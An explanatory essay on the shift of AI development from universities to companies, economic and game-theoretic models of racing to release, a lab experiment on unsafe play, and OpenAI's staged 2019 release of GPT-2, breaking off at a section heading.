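# Who controls AI development, and how company, university and government incentives affect the pace of release

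## How AI development moved from universities to companies

From the 1950s until the early 2010s, universities did much of the leading research in artificial intelligence (AI), and in the United States the federal government paid for most of it. A few large companies now build nearly all of the most capable systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, mostly decide for themselves what to build, how long to test it and when to release it.

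The change matters for safety because organisations gain and lose different things when a new system comes out. A company that releases early may win customers before its rivals do. A university researcher gains mainly by publishing first, and a government agency may care more about security, or about blame if something goes wrong. An organisation's conduct also depends on what it can do. Many people overlook this when they conclude that companies rush while universities and governments are careful. A university that cannot afford to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no such model to release early or delay.

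### Public money and university laboratories

The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, "artificial intelligence" began as a brand to win funding for the workshop. Companies were involved from the start. Two of the four organisers worked for them, Nathaniel Rochester at IBM and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The other two, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, were academics. McCarthy, Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon founded the three leading AI laboratories, at Stanford, MIT and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. These four men were among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

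The federal government provided the vast majority of university research funds in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). According to the same history, most federal support for AI came from the Defense Department, mainly from its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside researchers to work on technology of possible military use. Civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation and NASA also contributed. For the first ten to fifteen years, DARPA asked for few immediate applications, so university laboratories could follow their own questions and train graduate students.

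Later funding had more specific goals. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA pursued machine intelligence through a programme called Strategic Computing, whose projects included a self-driving vehicle and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

Some of this publicly funded research took decades to become useful to companies. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, cite Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and reward. National Science Foundation grants supported Barto's research long before companies had a use for it, and the technique is now part of every major AI system. The example is fair, although Taufer and colleagues had reason to choose a flattering one because they were writing for the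 Computing Research Association, which represents university departments among others and was asking for more federal money.

Universities were never the only places that did serious research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites Bell Labs, the Manhattan Project and the RAND Corporation as sources of important twentieth-century science. Companies had always done research alongside universities, but in the 2010s universities began to lose the means to do the same research.

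### What changed around 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered an image-recognition contest with a program now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the output fits a collection of examples. The group used about 1.2 million labelled photographs that other academics had collected, and two graphics chips of the kind sold for video games. A university could afford all of this. Within months Google bought the small company the three had founded.

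The economics turned against universities because deep learning kept improving with scale. Larger networks trained on more examples gave better results, and the larger the network, the more examples it needed. A common rule of thumb for language models shows what this does to cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one):

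C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A laboratory that makes its model ten times larger and also gives it ten times more text therefore needs a hundred times the compute, the field's word for the computing power used to train or run a model. After a decade of such steps, two gaming chips no longer went far. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to develop, a figure that Taufer and colleagues cite.

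Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* explains that AI lacks the division possible in many sciences, where universities keep to basic research and leave products to companies, because one piece of work in AI is often both. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain, a Google laboratory, devised the transformer, a basic advance in network design. Companies put it into their models almost at once, and ChatGPT depends on it. Industry had overtaken academia in producing significant models two years earlier, in 2015, according to the investment firm BOND.

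### Compute, data and people

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in three inputs that modern AI research needs: compute, data and skilled people. Many later accounts rely on their figures. Companies led in all three inputs, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The shift from universities to companies is clearest in compute. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to Brookings. This figure uses parameter counts as a stand-in for computing power, so it is only a rough guide to the gap. Academic researchers also face shortages. On Canada's national research computing platform, demand for graphics processors rose 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

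Since then, ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every chip owner. Universities can rent time on these companies' machines. The biggest cloud companies have also quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

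The case that companies lead because they have more data is weaker than people usually suppose. Language models learn in large part from text on the public web, which a university could also download. The standard example of the companies' advantage is that WhatsApp's users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, and the figure therefore reflects the size of the business more than the data it can train on. Chesterman and Loy attribute much of the companies' advantage to a "cavalier attitude towards intellectual property" that no serious university would permit. Their wording is harsh, and both are university administrators. If they are right, companies are ahead largely because they accept more legal risk, and public money would do little to change that.

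AI researchers also moved to companies. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. In the life sciences, the share was between 30% and 40% over the same period. The number of AI faculty leaving US computer science departments for industry also rose eightfold from 2006. When professors leave, their departments lose the students they would have trained.

All three inputs depend on money. In 2021, US federal agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI research, and the European Union planned to spend about $1.2 billion. Google had spent about $1.5 billion in 2019 on one subsidiary, the London laboratory DeepMind. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson put industry's worldwide spending on AI in 2021 at more than $340 billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the industry total is worldwide and covers more than research, while the US figure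 excludes the Defense Department, historically the largest public funder. However, no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap.

As companies gained more of the inputs to AI research, they also produced more of the leading results. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, companies working alone or with universities held the top result 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time by 2022. Publishing changed much less, with the share of papers at leading AI conferences that had at least one company author rising from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

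### Where new PhDs go now

More recent figures on new AI PhDs don't show a continuing shift to industry. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports in its education chapter that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024. It also says that the share going to industry "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia.

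Companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, but their share fell from 77% to 65% because universities hired many more. University hiring nearly doubled, from 79 to 145, which accounts for 66 of the 80 additional graduates. Most of the rest went to government and industry. Companies still hired about twice as many of the 2024 graduates as universities did.

Percentages from different publications may not be directly comparable. For 2022, Taufer and colleagues put industry's share at 71% and Stanford HAI puts it at 77%, probably because some calculations include unemployed or self-employed graduates and others leave them out.

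The turn towards universities also probably did not last. The figures come from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey, whose newest edition covers 2025. Among new PhDs in all of computing, not just AI, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. AI graduates may have behaved differently, but if they followed the same pattern, industry's lower share in 2024 was temporary.

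The survey data are incomplete. Departments fill in the survey, and on average 73% of the American institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). In 2025 the departments did not know where more than a quarter of their American graduates went. The counts also don't show whether graduates took the jobs they preferred or the ones available, since a hiring freeze at a few large companies would produce the same numbers as a new preference for university work.

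### Counting notable models

Companies produced 87 of the world's 95 "notable" AI models in 2025, or over 90%, according to Stanford HAI, which took the data from Epoch AI in February 2026. Universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and two were classed as "other". OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the total.

A notable model is one that Epoch AI marks as such, and its tests are not neutral between the sectors. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

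- it gave the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark or a comparable test;
- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it cost more than $1 million to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more;
- it has historical significance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable.

A company's model can meet Epoch AI's conditions on cost and users within weeks of launch, while a university model that breaks no record may need years to collect enough citations. Industry's share of models from recent years therefore probably looks somewhat larger now than it will later. Epoch AI can also take months to add less prominent models, and it covers specialised areas such as audio less thoroughly, where a small academic team has a better chance of doing good work.

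If the 2025 count missed ten university models, industry's share would fall from 92% to 83%, still a large majority. The totals differ between editions. The February data gave the United States 50 notable models for 2025 and China 30, whereas the web edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has 59 and 35. Industry's share is above 90% in both editions.

Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* assigns models to sectors based on their authors' employers. A model counts as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and later adopted a for-profit structure, counts as industry. The sector labels do not show who paid for a model or who had final say over its release.

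The largest omission from Epoch AI's count is models that companies train and use privately. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists, and these models often have none. The count therefore mostly records what organisations chose to announce. This seriously limits its use for studying the pace of release, because the models a company holds back are the most likely to be missing.

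Universities still lead by other measures. They produced 68% of 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, compared with 11.5% from industry and 12.4% from government institutions, according to Stanford HAI. Among each year's hundred most-cited AI papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This fall may reflect growing secrecy at companies, which fits the rest of the evidence better than a recovery in academic research. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and the leading laboratories have stopped publishing details such as model size. Universities have lost the ability to build, or even closely inspect, the systems that many of their papers are about.

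### The parts of control

Broadly speaking, companies now control AI, but that control consists of several powers that different bodies can hold. These are paying for the work, owning the finished model, deciding whether and when others may use it, and being able to forbid that use. Owning a model in practice means having its trained parameters, called weights, and the legal rights over them.

In the early university laboratories, control of research was divided. DARPA paid for the work, while the researchers largely chose their own problems and decided when to publish. The university could own what they invented. Stanford, for example, patented PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that two of its graduate students devised and built Google on.

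A modern company often funds AI development, owns the resulting models and decides when to release them. Google, for example, pays for DeepMind, owns its models and can choose their release dates. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but such an investment does not automatically give the investor a vote on launch dates. The investor's influence depends on contracts and on who sits on the board, and it can change even if the engineers' employer stays the same.

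The power to forbid belongs mainly to governments, through laws on product safety, exports or national security. A government can have this power even if it has not paid for a model and could not build one. Suppliers have a similar power, because a developer that lost access to chips or rented computers would have to slow down, whatever its board had decided. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

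A government's control over an AI system depends on whether it funded the university laboratory that developed the system, bought the finished product, or can block its sale. A cautious company board can do little once the company has given the model away.

### Kinds of release

The word "release" also covers several different acts. A public release makes a model available to the general public as a product or a download. Most companies sell access and keep the model on their own computers, where they can monitor how people use it, change it, and switch it off. Users reach it through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. API access was the most common arrangement in 2025 and applied to 45 of the 95 notable models.

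Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. The licence may restrict use, for instance to non-commercial research, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, the developer can publish a warning or a better version, but the original stays in circulation. An open-weight release may also not include the training code, which was open source for only four of the notable models of 2025.

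A limited release gives a model only to selected outside organisations, such as business partners, security researchers or a government agency. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model, before public release or without one. Employees may use it to write software or help design the next model, so it can have real effects without the public knowing it exists. Stanford HAI classes models in both situations as "unreleased", but the two are quite different for safety because in a limited release at least someone outside the company has seen the model at work.

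Withholding a model also has only a temporary effect. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI. If that gap holds, a company that withholds a new ability can expect a developer it has no influence over to release a comparable model for free download within six months.

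## What theory and experiments say about incentives to release early

A developer that has trained a model can release it immediately or spend longer on safety testing, done by the developer or by outside evaluators. Longer testing may uncover a dangerous fault, but it gives rivals time to release first. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models, and a few have run experiments. Most of this work is about companies, but universities and governments can have reasons to hurry too.

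### What each kind of organisation gains

An AI company earns revenue from its models, and a visible lead helps it win market share, attract investment and hire skilled staff. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), being first can also bring lasting advantages, because the first company can patent an invention or keep it secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) points out that large AI models cost a great deal to train but very little to supply to one more customer. This strengthens the incentive to be first, because a company that wins customers early can spread the training cost over more of them.

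Coming second has advantages too. A later company can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, accept that being first may matter little in AI, which would give companies less reason to race. The best closed models have only a short lead over open-weight ones, and this could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to release early. A company that will soon lose its lead has less to protect, but each month of testing also takes up a larger share of the time in which it can profit.

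Academic researchers depend on credit for grants, promotion and prizes, and most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Economists call this the priority rule. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) contrasts science, where knowledge is treated as a public good, with technology, where private parties seek income from their discoveries. The priority rule suits science because researchers must disclose a finding to get credit for it, whereas a company may profit more by keeping the finding secret. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the rule as an efficient way to spread researchers across competing projects.

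The priority rule also encourages haste. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this database to compare proteins likely to attract many citations with those likely to attract few. Researchers finished the structures likely to be highly cited over two months faster, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

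Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups whose task was to cover a wide range of proteins, and who published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups. Scientists from several fields also reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. These results are good evidence that academics rush when the reward goes to the first to publish. A university post alone does not make researchers careful, but public money seems to reduce the rush if it comes with a different task.

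Losing such a race is rarely disastrous. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish, according to Hill and Stein (2023), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*.

Governments want security and prestige, and officials want to avoid blame. An official who approves a system that then causes a disaster is easy to blame, while few people notice the benefits lost when an official delays a safe one. This favours caution, but fear of a rival country favours speed. Whether a government hurries or delays therefore depends largely on which failure its officials expect to be blamed for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a chance of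 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, a company has a model ready for release. Three more months of tests would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 2%. An accident would cost society 1,000 in total, of which the company would bear 100. The delay alone would cost the company 5 in lost sales.

Without a rival, the company tests because testing lowers its expected accident costs by more than it loses by waiting. Testing cuts the chance of an accident that would cost 100 by eight percentage points, which saves 8 on average, while waiting loses 5.

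Now suppose a rival is close behind. First place is worth 60, and delaying release raises the company's chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. That adds 30 to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to 35, while waiting saves only 8. The company therefore releases at once. It would do the same if the delay raised that chance by only six points.

The company's choice ignores the 900 of accident costs that fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. If the company had to pay the full 1,000, testing would save it 80. This is more than 35, so it would test again despite the rival. In general, the company tests if

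r × L > d + q × V

where r is the reduction in the chance of an accident, L is what an accident costs the company, d is the direct cost of delay, q is the added chance of losing first place and V is the value of first place. For society the case for testing is stronger, because the 60 that one company loses by coming second goes to another company.

The rival faces the same choice. Suppose the two companies are identical, each has an even chance of coming first if they release together, and each again pays only 100 for an accident. The table shows the company's expected result, counting the prize, the accident costs and the delay.

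| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 23 | −7 |
| **Company releases early** | 50 | 20 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains 27 by releasing early. If both companies reason this way, each ends up with 20, although each would have had 23 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In AI it can produce a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others might, and all end up less safe than they would prefer.

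### Models of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

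Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. However, the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

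s = µ / (e × n)

with s never going above 1. A higher µ makes the race safer because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, for example, two teams both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, the safety level s falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the risk to 20%. In this version of the model, the risk is lower when there are fewer teams or when they mind less about losing to one another.

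Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 0% when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, a leader with a small lead over the runner-up must cut precautions to stay ahead, however capable it is.

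There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the risk because they make a weak team less likely to win.

Public benchmarks let AI companies compare their systems closely, so the industry most resembles the public version of the model. This doesn't mean companies should hide everything, because knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing how carefully it tests, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. The model also has a single finish line and leaves out customers, courts and second chances. Real companies release one system after another, and Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a race to stay ahead with no final winner.

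*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and shifts them towards speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good on average. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

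*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, then it doesn't affect a competitor's choice between moving first and moving second. This may help explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and still build quickly. But the argument depends on the assumption that one firm's restraint would do little to reduce the danger.

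Policies that sound cautious can backfire in these models. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources allow more safety work, so a limit on compute could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Mergers reduce the pressure to rush by leaving fewer competitors, but Vipra and Korinek warn that a few companies with monopoly profits could afford larger models and reach dangerous abilities sooner.

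According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly promises to move more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. This gives some support to the "race to the top" argument that a careful leader can draw its rivals towards safer practice. But it is hard to make the promise convincing, because the firm could gain by breaking it.

### When competition does not erode safety

Competition doesn't always make products dangerous. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet competition has not driven them to keep lowering their safety standards. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe medicines costly for the companies that sell them. AI companies face similar pressures, but in 2019 these seemed weaker than in more established industries.

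Reputation is one such pressure, because a company that hopes to keep its customers for years will lose more from an accident than the immediate damages. In the worked example, if an accident also cost the company 350 in lost future business, testing would save it 36 and waiting would still cost 35, so it would test despite its rival. Some customers will also pay more for a reliable model, which makes careful testing profitable even if no accident happens.

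However, customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Few buyers can inspect a large AI model, and even its developer may not be able to explain its decisions or predict its failures. Concern for reputation is therefore better at preventing faults that customers notice quickly, such as wrong answers or lost files, than rare but serious dangers, which may stay hidden until after the company has won the market.

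Liability can work even if customers cannot judge safety, because it makes the company pay for harm afterwards. It doesn't need to cover all the harm. In the worked example, the company would test if it had to pay for about 44% of the total. But a court must be able to connect the harm to a particular company, which is hard for diffuse harms such as a general loss of trust in online information.

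A company also cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example had assets of only 300, testing would save it at most 24, even with full legal liability, and it would release early. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which most need preventing. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate losses, but a large enough accident would exceed what the insurer could pay too.

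*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 and found a similar mismatch between responsibility and vulnerability. The experts held developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing the risks, but judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Their average estimate was a 16.6% chance that competition among developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. That figure summarizes opinion, and the survey's definition of "catastrophic" included financial losses of $100 billion, far short of human extinction.

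Another argument for early release is that developers learn from use. Users try things that testers did not think of, and a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. If the likely harms are small and reversible, developers may learn more from a few months of use than from a few months of testing. Askell and colleagues object that this approach exposes the public to failures that could be irreversible or catastrophic. The argument is also weaker for open-weight models, which the developer cannot withdraw.

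Competition affects more than the length of testing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulates how well tests keep up with improving models. Competition between laboratories can leave too few resources for good tests, so a company could test for a long time and still miss the danger. It can also stop developers from acting on the results.

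If outside pressures are too weak, companies could agree among themselves to be careful. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

- each company trusts the others to cooperate;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
- a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate;
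- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the worked example, the company would gain 27 by releasing early even if it were certain that its rival would test, so trust alone would not be enough. An agreement would need a penalty larger than 27, or the prospect of many more races. Suppose a company that cheats once permanently loses its rival's cooperation. It gains 27 immediately and gives up 3 in every later race, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of another race after each one is at least 90%. The figures are invented, but the problem is realistic when first place is worth much more than the shared benefit of testing.

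Other industries have tried to police themselves. The American nuclear industry has a body that inspects plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. Competition law restricts agreements between rival AI companies, and Vipra and Korinek suggest that competition authorities clarify which safety agreements they permit.

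### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in a race like this. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The participants' average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

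Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of game money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

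Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which version of the game the pair was playing.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's choices among ordinary gambles to predict their play in the race. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

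In a treatment the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). The difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the players' characteristics and the course of the game.

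The size of the prize may explain why the risk level mattered so little. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round game, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins. Even in the 90% treatment, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 units. Some Unsafe play was therefore attractive at every risk level.

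The title's claim about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not preregistered. The clearest pattern was that participants responded to each other's choices. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the preregistered regression, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

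The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In one of the two fullest models, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out first-round choices, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore overstates the results.

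A laboratory game of this kind provides only limited evidence about firms. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without competition. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm millions of people who had no say in the release. Participants played for about 20 minutes for a bonus of at most £5. A company has directors, lawyers and investors, and it may compete with several rivals for years.

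The finding that people respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own is still plausible for companies, because similar behaviour is common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Hill and Stein's protein data are better evidence for the broader claim that competition leads to careless work, because they record real projects by researchers whose careers depended on the results. But those researchers were not deciding whether to release an AI model, and the best evidence on that decision is what AI developers have done.

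## GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's change from non-profit to company

OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit with the stated purpose of developing AI to benefit humanity. Its founders included Sam Altman, who now runs it, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Less than four weeks later it set up a company to raise money from investors. Its history is therefore a good test of whether an organisation's legal form determines how carefully it releases models.

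### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, but did worse on technical subjects and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

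OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts and spam. On 14 February 2019 it published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but because of these concerns it withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

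At that point OpenAI had no timetable for releasing the rest, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish increasingly large versions, up to the full model, while watching for harm.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
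| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI also released the larger versions to selected partners. By August, research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin were studying the full model.

### What OpenAI found about misuse

The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported the results in August, in the same post that released the 774-million-parameter version, and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

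By November the researchers had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That was reasonable, but the small increase also means that most of the risk from believable text was already present after the August release.

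The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The result showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had done so.

OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's text, which caught about 95% of that text. If such a program also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and a website received 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, the program would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones. About five of every six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

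OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used downloaded copies and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Until then, the public had also only had the smaller versions.

### The dispute over withholding

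Many academics objected. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia and taught at the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Others thought well-funded malicious groups could build their own version, so withholding GPT-2 mainly hurt honest researchers. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before the announcement, and several wrote about a text generator too dangerous to release.

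The complaint about reproducibility had merit, because without the dataset and training code, other researchers could not repeat the training or fully check the results. OpenAI had also chosen the published samples by hand, although it said so and considered them fairly representative. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was seeking publicity. The announcement brought it attention just before it went looking for investors, but OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

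Defenders of the staged release cared less about GPT-2 itself than about the models that would follow. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security have long debated when to publish dangerous findings, but AI researchers had little practice at it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes staged release as a way to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. By November 2019 other developers had released larger models, so further delay would have protected nobody. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

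The critics were probably right about GPT-2, which caused no known disaster. That doesn't refute the defenders, because a rehearsal should happen before the danger is serious. A better objection is that this rehearsal was too easy. OpenAI had no product to sell and no customers to lose, so in the worked example's terms, both the direct cost of delay and the value of first place were small. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory will do when it has more to lose by waiting.

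### Two replications by students

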